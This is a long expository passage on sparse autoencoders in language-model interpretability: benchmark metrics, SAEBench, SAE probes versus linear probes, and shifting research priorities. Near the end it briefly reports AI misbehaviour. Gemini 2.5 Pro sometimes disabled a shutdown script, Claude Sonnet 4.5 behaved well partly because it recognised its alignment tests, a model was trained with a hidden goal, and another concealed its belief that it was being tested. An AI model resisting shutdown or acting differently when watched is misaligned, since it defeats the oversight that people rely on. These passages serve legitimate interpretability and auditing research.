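Gao and colleagues also warned that a better curve was not the real goal. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could have a latent for every possible direction, so it would reconstruct every activation perfectly, yet be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

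An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose French has direction (1, 0), law has direction (0, 1), and three kinds of token are equally common. One SAE has a latent for each concept. A second SAE has these two latents and a third with direction (0.8, 0.6), which fires at strength 5 on French legal text.

| Token | Activation | Active latents, two-latent SAE | Active latents, three-latent SAE |
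|---|---|---|---|
| French | (4, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Law | (0, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| French law | (4, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| Average (L0) | | 1.33 | 1 |

Both SAEs have zero error, and the three-latent SAE is sparser, so it looks better. But its French latent no longer fires on French legal text, which makes that latent a worse detector of French.

An SAE could instead have 100 latents with directions spaced evenly around the plane, where only the closest one fires. Every activation is within 1.8 degrees of one of these directions, so on average this SAE leaves only about 0.03% of the squared length unexplained, with an L0 of 1. It does equally well on any text because the directions were chosen without using any text.

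Real SAEs are far from this limit. If activations in 768 dimensions could point anywhere, explaining 90% of their squared length with one latent at a time would take roughly 10³⁸³ latents. The three-latent case is the practical danger, because an SAE can improve its position on the curve by learning combinations or through absorption.

### Anthropic's tanh penalty

Researchers at Anthropic had run into the problem by February 2024, before most of the new designs appeared. They wanted to stop the L1 penalty from shrinking strong activations, so they replaced it with

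$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

where $f$ is a latent's strength and $A$ and $B$ are constants. Near zero, this penalty has slope $A$, like an L1 penalty of that weight, so it still discourages weak activations. For strong activations it levels off. In the earlier shrinkage example, an L1 weight of 0.1 made a latent that should fire at 4 fire at 3.95. With $A = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, the tanh penalty would lower it by less than 0.0001.

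The new SAEs did better on both L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a larger number of latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. L0 doesn't measure how the firing is spread over the latents.

The researchers tried a wide range of values for both constants and several small changes to the architecture, but nothing fixed the problem. They wondered whether L1 works partly because it penalises strong activations. The simplest version of this theory implies that a large enough tanh penalty would also eliminate the frequent latents. It did not, and they dropped the method.

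This was an informal note without published figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect was. But it is a direct example of both standard measures improving while the latents got worse. Templeton and colleagues mentioned it again in May, in the limitations section of their paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. They also wrote that most machine learning research has a principled objective to optimise, whereas theirs was only a proxy for interpretability. They didn't know how to trade reconstruction error against sparsity, or how they would recognise a good trade-off.

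### Scoring by description length

In October 2024, Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed a different measure in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). Imagine sending a model's activations to a friend, who needs to rebuild them to within some tolerance $\varepsilon$. You send the latents' strengths for each activation, along with the decoder that turns them back into activations. The description length is the number of bits this takes, and the best SAE is the one with the shortest description that meets the tolerance:

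$$\mathrm{MDL}_\varepsilon(x) = \min \mathrm{DL}(\mathrm{SAE}) \quad \text{where} \quad \mathrm{Loss}(x, \hat{x}) < \varepsilon$$

The loss can be either the reconstruction error or the change in the model's next-token loss.

Counting bits takes into account the total number of latents, which L0 ignores. As a rough illustration, an SAE with 16,384 latents needs 14 bits to identify each active one. If each strength takes another 8 bits, 40 active latents take 880 bits. With 65,536 latents, identifying each active one takes 16 bits, so the larger SAE uses fewer bits only if it meets the same tolerance with 36 or fewer active latents. The extreme SAE with 10³⁸³ latents has an L0 of 1, but identifying its one active latent takes about 1,270 bits, before counting the bits needed to send its enormous decoder.

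Description length doesn't obviously solve the problem Anthropic found, though. One latent that fires on half of all tokens takes 1 bit per token to record whether it fires. Fifty latents that each fire on 1% of tokens have the same combined L0 but take about 4 bits per token in total. At equal error, the measure would favor the frequent latent. Someone also has to choose the tolerance, and the shortest description of an activation need not be the one the model uses. Ayonrinde later explored a description-length test for SAEBench with two of its other developers, but the test is not among the suite's eight measures.

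### What SAEBench measured

The *SAEBench* team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. All of them saw the same data in the same order, and L0 ranged from about 20 to 1,000. The suite has eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from reconstructions |
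| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict, from an explanation, which passages activate a latent |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents classify text, for example by language or profession |
| Absorption | How often first-letter latents miss words that other latents have taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether edits change one fact about a city or person and preserve others |
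| Unlearning | Whether edits remove hazardous biology knowledge and preserve other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents makes a biased classifier ignore the bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier |

The last two were new. Spurious correlation removal turns a test like the earlier one with professors and nurses into a score. The researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the biased classifier on balanced data:

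$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 74% and the unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 14/35, or 40%. The team set latents to zero rather than steer with them because steering a few latents can change behaviour even when a concept is spread over many, but removing the concept completely requires finding all of its latents.

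### Where better reconstruction didn't help

On Gemma, with fewer than about 100 active latents, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated and Matryoshka SAEs, then a design called p-annealing, and finally ordinary ReLU SAEs. Other measures ranked them differently. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than p-annealing but consistently had more absorption. The largest ReLU SAEs got the best single-latent probing scores of any design when more than 200 latents were active.

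Size had a similar effect. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design, but it increased absorption and made most designs worse at spurious correlation removal. The decline in spurious correlation removal persisted when the team removed different numbers of latents, so it doesn't seem to be only because removing 20 latents affects a smaller share of a larger SAE.

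On its other measures, the team found it hard to tell apart the designs that had focused on reconstruction. According to the SAEBench paper, Anthropic's own interpretability tests in August 2024 also showed most variants to be about equally good and better than the standard ReLU SAE. So the new designs had improved on the original, but small differences between their curves meant little.

One claim in the December announcement turned out to be wrong. The team had written that researchers adopted TopK and JumpReLU in pursuit of better curves, and that this made absorption much worse. By March 2025, the team had retrained its ReLU SAEs with a better method, and they now had the most absorption of all. The team thought that many dead latents had made the earlier ReLU SAEs look better than they were.

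### Matryoshka and matching pursuit

Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, are the clearest example of a misleading sparsity-reconstruction curve. They came fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered at low L0, but between about 40 and 200 active latents they did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the two new ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* argues that somewhat worse reconstruction is expected, because the nested loss stops the SAE from using feature splitting and absorption to reduce the number of active latents.

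The Matryoshka design often lost its advantage above 200 active latents, and on Pythia-160M it was no better at spurious correlation removal. The SAEBench team suspected that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work.

Chanin's 2026 audit also weakens the evidence from two of the five wins. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features of artificial data, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, at its usual setting, had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features.

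Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments with known features are better evidence that Matryoshka latents are good despite weaker reconstruction, because the experiments don't depend on either score. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before looking for the next. In these experiments, they explained the most variance of the five designs tested, but their latents matched the true features poorly.

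The researchers then varied the number of dimensions while keeping the number of features at 16,384. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, matching pursuit explained more of the variance even though its latents became less accurate, while every other design explained less. Matching pursuit was apparently using chance overlaps between directions to reduce the error. Similarly, the 100 evenly spaced directions in the invented example give a low error because there is a direction near every activation.

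### In defence of the proxies

Reconstruction measures need little computation and no labels. On one consumer graphics card, SAEBench's sparsity and reconstruction measures take about 9 minutes per SAE, while all eight tests take about 110 minutes, plus two and a half hours of setup. In a comment on the *SAEBench* announcement, Adam Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B costs about $1. A researcher trying dozens of ideas at that price needs a quick way to discard the bad ones.

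The proxies are also related to other measures of quality. When Gao and colleagues kept L0 at 128 and varied only the number of latents, downstream loss and KL divergence fell smoothly as reconstruction error fell. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a lower training loss tended to have more interpretable latents and fewer dead ones, provided the sparsity penalty had a sensible weight. An April 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, adds that losses computed with different penalty weights are not comparable. The team chose the weight that gave the most useful latents.

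These findings support comparisons between SAEs of the same design more than comparisons across designs. Gao and colleagues themselves found that TopK SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than other designs with the same reconstruction error, so the relationship between reconstruction error and damage to predictions depends on the design.

A very bad score is still informative. The SAEBench team called a good curve "necessary but not sufficient", and ReLU SAEs, which had the worst curve, also did worse than every other design on four of the measures that don't involve reconstruction. A good score is less informative, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on downstream loss and KL divergence, and sometimes beat them. However, the constraint still left those directions considerable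 room to learn.

### Comparing SAEs in 2026

By May 2026, SAEBench had become the de facto standard, according to Chanin, who audited it and recommends dropping two of its tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The most reliable measure Chanin tested was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin repeated each test with new random seeds and found that a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs was enough to be meaningful on sae-probes with five latents. On targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents removed, the difference had to be 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

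Sparse probing also tracked the true features fairly well on artificial data, but its scores bunched near the maximum. Probes using 16 latents identified single features with more than 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Reconstruction error separated SAEs more cleanly than any measure of latent quality did. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design with different numbers of nested groups, each from three random starts. On several measures, including single-latent sparse probing, a different version scored best from each start, so a researcher who had trained each version only once would have picked the best one largely by chance.

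Artificial data with known features avoids much of this noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using it to develop new designs quickly, then testing the promising ones on real language models. They still plot variance explained against L0, but alongside two measures of how well the latents match the true features. For real models, the SAEBench team recommends comparing designs at several sparsity levels between 20 and 200 active latents, because many of the benchmark's scores depend strongly on L0. The team also advises against combining the scores into a single number, since the best SAE for one task may be a poor choice for another.

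## Early 2025 and after: comparisons with simpler methods

SAEBench mostly compared SAEs with one another, but a developer who wants to detect dangerous requests has to choose between an SAE and a linear probe. From autumn 2024, several groups compared the two directly, and the linear probe usually performed better. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put much of its effort into SAEs, made research on them a lower priority.

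### Why latents might make good probes

A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the activation, plus a constant. For Gemma 2 9B, that is 3,585 parameters, enough to separate almost any 3,585 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Penalising large weights reduces this risk of overfitting, but a probe trained on little data can still learn accidental patterns instead of the concept.

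An SAE probe is a classifier that uses the strengths of a few latents instead of the whole activation. If one latent already represents the concept, training only has to find it, and picking one latent out of 131,072 takes 17 yes-or-no choices. A few examples might therefore be enough, and a few wrong labels should do little harm. The probe should also keep working on unfamiliar text, because it is less able to rely on coincidences in the training examples. These expected benefits depend on the SAE having a latent that represents the concept and fires reliably.

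### Anthropic's biology classifier

In October 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, reported preliminary results for prompts related to biological weapons. They trained one classifier on raw activations from a model's middle layer and another on SAE latents, using synthetic prompts labelled harmful or harmless. They tried using only the last token of each prompt, and also max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation across all the prompt's tokens.

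Their measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. With max-pooling, the latents roughly matched or slightly beat raw activations on synthetic prompts. On a test set called "human", raw activations from Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better. The latents had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where they scored 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

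Although the team had helped the SAEs by training them on extra biology text, it still called raw activations a strong baseline and thought they might be preferable where accuracy mattered most. The SAE's reconstruction error, used alone, also classified prompts about as well as the latents did. The team didn't investigate why, but suspected that shrinkage leaves a trace of every active latent in the error.

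The latents were more clearly useful for finding mistakes in the data. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless training prompts. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers labelled almost all of them harmless, so the latent had exposed a weakness that the raw-activation classifier shared. Additions suggested by the raw classifier's most heavily weighted coordinates worked much less well, but single coordinates of the residual stream are a weak baseline.

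### 113 datasets and four difficult settings

Tests on a single subject can't show how often SAE probes help. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, February 2025) compared them with other methods on 113 datasets. Each dataset is built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. The main tests used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs, and the team repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

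To build an SAE probe, they recorded each latent's strength on the last token of every training prompt. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared the SAE probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

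With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on any given test set by luck. To avoid this, the researchers used a procedure they called the "quiver of arrows". It simulates a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and only then measures it on test data. The value of SAEs is the change in the test score when the practitioner can also try SAE probes. For noisy labels and changed distributions, validation data would mislead the practitioner, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

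| Setting | What the researchers did | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Trained on up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly lower scores |
| Scarce data | Cut the training set to as few as 2 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | Varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% | No meaningful gain |
| Noisy labels | Flipped up to half of the labels | No meaningful gain |
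| Changed distribution | Translated or otherwise altered the test prompts of eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

Adding methods to a toolkit can lower scores because each one is another chance to pick a method that did well on the validation data by luck. The practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets in ordinary conditions and for up to 40 in the harder settings, so SAE probes did have a chance to improve the results. Google DeepMind's researchers later interpreted the results a little more favourably, seeing a possible advantage for SAEs with very noisy labels or very little data.

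In one of the failures on altered text, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE had a latent for this phrase with an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French translations, because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Anthropic's result on translated prompts was the opposite, and Templeton and colleagues had found multilingual latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Whether latents carry over to other languages evidently depends on the model, the SAE or the concept.

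The team also considered whether the SAE probes had relied on irrelevant latents. Removing the latents that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUC on altered text by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, but these gains were much smaller than the drop from familiar to altered text. The main problem was that even relevant latents failed on the altered text.

Across eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU SAE to Matryoshka, probing scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

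### Baselines that caught up

Kantamneni and colleagues then looked for the source of Anthropic's small advantage. Anthropic had max-pooled the raw activations as well as the latents, taking the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt. This makes sense for latents, which are silent unless something activates them, but not for coordinates with no meaning of their own. A better baseline learns which tokens matter. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, an attention-pooled probe computes

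$$\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

The direction $v$ reads the concept, as in an ordinary linear probe, and $q$ determines how much weight each token gets.

When SAE probes and baselines both used only the last token, the SAE probes outperformed the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 of the datasets, max-pooling the latents raised this share to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use attention pooling. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from using the whole prompt, which doesn't require an SAE.

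*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing every favourable result to pooling. Other studies that reported good classification with latents also differed in their models, latent selection and classifiers, so pooling may not explain their results.

The baselines also matched SAEs at finding faults in data. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, the SAE latent that best separated the two fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI text usually ended with a full stop, while the human text more often ended with a space. The ordinary logistic regression probe revealed the same flaw, since it responded most strongly to punctuation when run over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

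In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels and was often right. A vote among three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression found many of the same errors, but it had learned from the bad labels and was considerably less accurate than the latent on the mislabelled sentences. Since the two had about the same accuracy overall, the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

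Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that probing is a proxy, and that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They did not present their results as a case against SAEs in general.

### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

Google DeepMind's study, which shared two authors with the 113-dataset paper, focused on one safety task. Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user of Gemma 2 9B's chat version wanted help with something harmful. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Another 3,850 examples came from other sources and included harmful requests disguised in ways not found in the training data, as well as harmless prompts that looked harmful.

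A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data, higher than the best single latents. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, sometimes bringing the best latent close to the linear probe. Probes that used five or more latents closed most of the gap, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, contrary to the team's prediction.

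The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 with the SAE trained further on chat. A fall from 0.999 to about 0.95 means the probe misranks roughly one pair of prompts in 20 instead of one in 1,000. Because these probes could use every latent at once, the reconstruction itself must have dropped or distorted some of the information they needed.

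The linear probe scored 0.999 on this task, so SAEs could have matched it but could hardly have beaten it. The probe had also benefited from an SAE. While inspecting the SAE's latents, the team noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and removed this and other accidental differences from the data before the main comparison. Otherwise, the probe would presumably have learned these differences and done worse on unfamiliar data.

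Apollo Research reached a similar result at about the same time on deceptive behaviour, where linear probes again beat SAE probes.

### What Google DeepMind decided

The team wrote that it was "less excited about research focused on understanding and improving SAEs" and would explore other areas, at least in the short term. It speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in SAEs, but it did not think they were useless or that everyone should stop working on them, and it was not committing to giving up on them itself.

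Smith and colleagues considered their probing results too weak to justify this change alone. They also cited the 113-dataset study, the poor results on unlearning and steering, and faults such as low sensitivity. They worried most about how hard it had been to find convincing successes. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, researchers should find it easier to identify important tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. The successes they knew of mostly concerned narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns.

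They still wanted others to study SAEs, but with less effort spent on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on understanding particular faults. They gave Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example, and said they might return to SAE research if the core problems became easier to solve. Meanwhile, they planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and how fine-tuning changes models.

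### Whether probing is a fair test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with part of this reasoning in the discussion under the post. Marks argued that even an SAE that broke activations perfectly into understandable parts might not produce probes that generalise better. Marks thought the experiments had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, that is a limitation of interpretability in general and is little evidence about SAEs.

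This objection is reasonable, and the DeepMind team had already conceded much of it. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were no longer sure an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The model may not represent harmful intent as a separate concept. If so, a correct SAE would have no latent for it, and the linear probe would be combining many features. But the objection doesn't apply to the test on reconstructions, because a complete SAE would have preserved the information whatever concepts the model used.

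A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision was based on many results together. The researcher would have accepted SAE probes that performed slightly worse, but took a large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Marks thought a fairer test would let a person choose which latents a classifier may use. Marks and others had done this with the classifier that confuses profession with gender, by removing latents that a person judged to be about gender. A person can pick out these latents without examples that separate gender from profession, which a linear probe for gender needs. This might matter for harder distinctions, such as whether a model is reporting what it believes or what it expects the user to believe, because suitable examples could be difficult to collect.

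Two replies weaken this argument. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words worked well on the same task, and Marks accepted this as a reason to be less confident in the method on harder problems. Another participant doubted that the situation would arise often, because a developer willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could make the missing examples with similar effort. Nobody in the exchange offered a practical case that settled the question.

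The two sides agreed on some points. One DeepMind researcher described SAEs as closer to a clustering method, which sorts unlabeled data into groups, than to a way of discovering the model's true directions. Marks agreed, and had never relied on SAEs for a complete and exact account of a model. Marks wrote that people who had hoped for such an account probably did need to change their views substantially.

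### Finding things nobody has labelled

The best remaining argument for SAEs is that they help researchers make discoveries. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (December 2025), the DeepMind team called them a powerful tool for discovery and gave three examples of what researchers had found with them: models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, a model can plan ahead without saying so, and one model had a hidden goal.

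The hidden goal came from an exercise in which some researchers trained a model to pursue a secret objective and others tried to discover it. This is close to what a safety auditor would need to do. But Marks, who had worked on the exercise, reported that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. An SAE may be more valuable to an auditor who has the model but not its training data.

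OpenAI used SAEs for a similar investigation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied why fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers compared the strengths of latents before and after the fine-tuning and found one for a "toxic persona", without having to know in advance that such a persona would be involved. Steering with this latent could increase or suppress the misbehaviour.

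The advantage of SAEs tends to disappear once researchers know what they want to study. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's alignment tests partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAE latents did not work better than the steering vector. The DeepMind team concluded that, for researchers with a clear target, it is better to build a dataset for it than to use an SAE.

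### Where SAEs were still in use in 2026

In December 2026, researchers still used SAEs to explore unexpected behaviour and the closely related transcoders to trace circuits. Linear and attention-based probes had become the usual choice at Google DeepMind for detecting a known concept. For exploration, new methods that describe activations in sentences had become an alternative to SAEs.

Google DeepMind moved furthest from SAEs. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that the interpretability team had shifted most of its effort elsewhere after "primarily negative results" on practical tasks. The team helped build probes that guard Gemini against misuse, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a group at Google with adding them to production systems. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about becoming "a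 big convert to probes".

Some of the team's other work doesn't need access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

The Google DeepMind team still released *Gemma Scope 2*. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, its SAEs use two earlier fixes, a form of the Matryoshka loss and a penalty on latents that fire very often. The team recommends the SAEs for finding latents connected to a behaviour and its transcoders for tracing circuits.

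Anthropic continued to use SAEs in its safety assessments. In February 2026, it reported experimenting with SAE latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Attribution graphs trace how latents influence one another, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, the company trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary. Anthropic then used gradients to find latents that influenced the model's behaviour, including ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass".

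In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presented a possible successor. One language model describes an activation in ordinary sentences, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. A reader gets a paragraph instead of a list of latents, each of which needs its own explanation. During the Opus 4.6 audit, this method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Software agents using the method also beat the baselines on a benchmark for investigating deliberately misaligned models.

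Like SAE training, the training of a natural language autoencoder doesn't require its descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Kantamneni and Marks, who had taken different positions on SAE probes, both worked on the project. Neuronpedia announced support for natural language autoencoders that month in Lin and Chanin's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which also announced a new batch of SAEs.

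Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its broader aims. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of misbehaviour and monitoring thoughts that models don't write down. One reason was that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less.

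Academic researchers kept improving SAEs, and some remained optimistic. Peng and colleagues argued in October 2026 that their results on embedding models show the promise of training larger ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a modified design and tests it by probing on four text-classification datasets. It repeats the test with five random seeds and includes probes on the full activation as a baseline, precautions that many SAE papers from 2024 lacked.

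Other researchers questioned whether a learned dictionary was needed. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers with most weights set to zero so that people could follow the circuits directly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argued that the MLP neurons of an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, are already understandable. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single main function, and written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage.

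That 95% came from comparisons with random text, which are an easy test for the same reason that random passages make explanations of latents look better than they are. The finding also applies to MLP neurons, not to the coordinates of the residual stream. But it challenges the reason for building SAEs. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition in an early image model, and that design flaws in that model had made its last layer hard to interpret. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. If it also holds for language models, researchers may be able to study many of their circuits without first training an SAE.

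## Why the warnings were slow to change research priorities

Researchers responded to most of the 2024 warnings with a new SAE design or a new test, often within a few months. The table pairs each warning with later work that addressed it, whether or not that work was meant as a reply.

| Warning | Date | Response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better scores came with less readable latents | February 2024 | SAEBench, December 2024 | Benchmark |
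| Reconstructions damaged the model's predictions | February and March 2024 | End-to-end SAEs, May 2024 | Repair |
| SAEs lacked latents for rare concepts | May 2024 | SAEs trained on one subject, autumn 2024 | Partial repair |
| SAEs did worse than dictionaries built from labels | May 2024 | Similar tests of gated and TopK SAEs, 2025 | Partial repair |
| Nobody had shown that SAEs beat simpler methods at practical tasks | May 2024 | Google DeepMind's announcement, March 2025 | Change of priorities |
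| Explanation scores favoured broad explanations | June 2024 | Detection and fuzzing scores, later in 2024 | New measure |
| Latents broke down into smaller parts | August 2024 | Matryoshka SAEs, December 2024 | Repair |
| General latents missed cases | September 2024 | Matryoshka SAEs, December 2024 | Repair |
| Much of the activation stayed unexplained | October 2024 | SAEs trained on medical text, 2025 | Partial repair |
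| Steering and unlearning had side effects | October and November 2024 | AxBench, January 2025 | Benchmark |

Researchers took longer to reconsider how much of their effort should go into SAEs at all. Google DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority ten months after the complaint that they had not beaten simpler methods. Some of the people involved have since explained the delay, and the order of events suggests further reasons.

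### Early critics

People doubted the usefulness of mechanistic interpretability before the SAE experiments of 2024. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion from December 2023, one participant argued that current work was far from useful and explained too little of models' performance. The first SAE results had made this participant more hopeful but did not change the conclusion.

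On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and gave a probability for each. The paper on Claude 3 Sonnet appeared later that month, and Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, counted three of the ten as achieved. The paper had shown, for example, that people judged the text activating a latent to be coherent, but it had not removed a harmful behaviour as effectively as other methods could. Casper's probabilities added up to 3.74, so the paper achieved 0.74 fewer than he had expected.

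Casper praised the experiments but objected that Anthropic had picked its examples by hand and had not compared SAEs with other methods. When a commenter asked whether the steering examples counted as a practical task, Casper replied that a fair test would choose the edits in advance and make them with both SAEs and existing methods. Casper also admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because SAEs need so much computation before they can be used to make any edits. AxBench made a similar comparison in January 2025.

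In the post, Casper also criticised Anthropic's publicity. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had claimed in a policy memo that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, and he thought Anthropic's presentation of its work had contributed to this claim. Commenters blamed the firm, since Anthropic had been open about how much remained unsolved. Another commenter pointed out that independent researchers could run many of the missing experiments but could not test whether SAEs worked on a model as large as Claude. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have tested scale first, though it left the comparisons to others.

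The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* had a deadline of 26 May 2025 and required a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers did not achieve eight, although that was a demanding threshold. Casper was not always pessimistic about SAEs. Later in 2024, forecasters gave them a 63% chance of beating other methods on a practical task within a year, and he thought this was too low.

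In August, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a more theoretical warning, writing in a personal capacity. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguished two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version holds that models represent many concepts as directions, and Smith thought the evidence supported it. The strong version holds that everything a model computes with is a direction that represents a concept. Many SAE projects also assumed that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. Finding thousands of clear latents is good evidence for the weak version, but not for the strong version or the added assumption.

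Smith gave the example of a program that counts how many times it has repeated a step. A model might keep a similar count, which would be a real variable in its computation but correspond to nothing in the text. A latent that captured this count perfectly would look meaningless to someone reading the passages on which it fires. A model's behavior might also reflect a fact or rule that no direction represents. A chess network could move knights correctly using many small heuristics, none of which represents the rule for how knights move.

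Smith, who worked on SAEs, wanted the essay to make researchers clear about the bet they were making with much of the field's talent, and did not intend it as an attack on SAEs. Seven months later, Smith was one of two lead authors on the post that announced the team's change of priorities.

By the end of 2024, researchers were discussing the problems in invited talks. Nanda (2024) assessed how well SAEs worked and discussed their biggest problems in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. At another workshop, Geiger (2024) argued in *The Current State of Interpretability and Ideas for Scaling Up* that SAE research had neglected the tools of causality, which test a claim about a model's internals by changing those internals. Specialists therefore knew about the problems well before March 2025, so ignorance can't explain the delay.

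### Faults that looked fixable

Researchers often treated faults in SAEs as something to repair, and several said so at the time. Gurnee described the excess damage from SAE errors as a clear target for better methods. In its forum summary *[Paper] A is for Absorption*, the absorption team noted how much effort was going into SAE training methods and hoped to give that work "a guiding signal".

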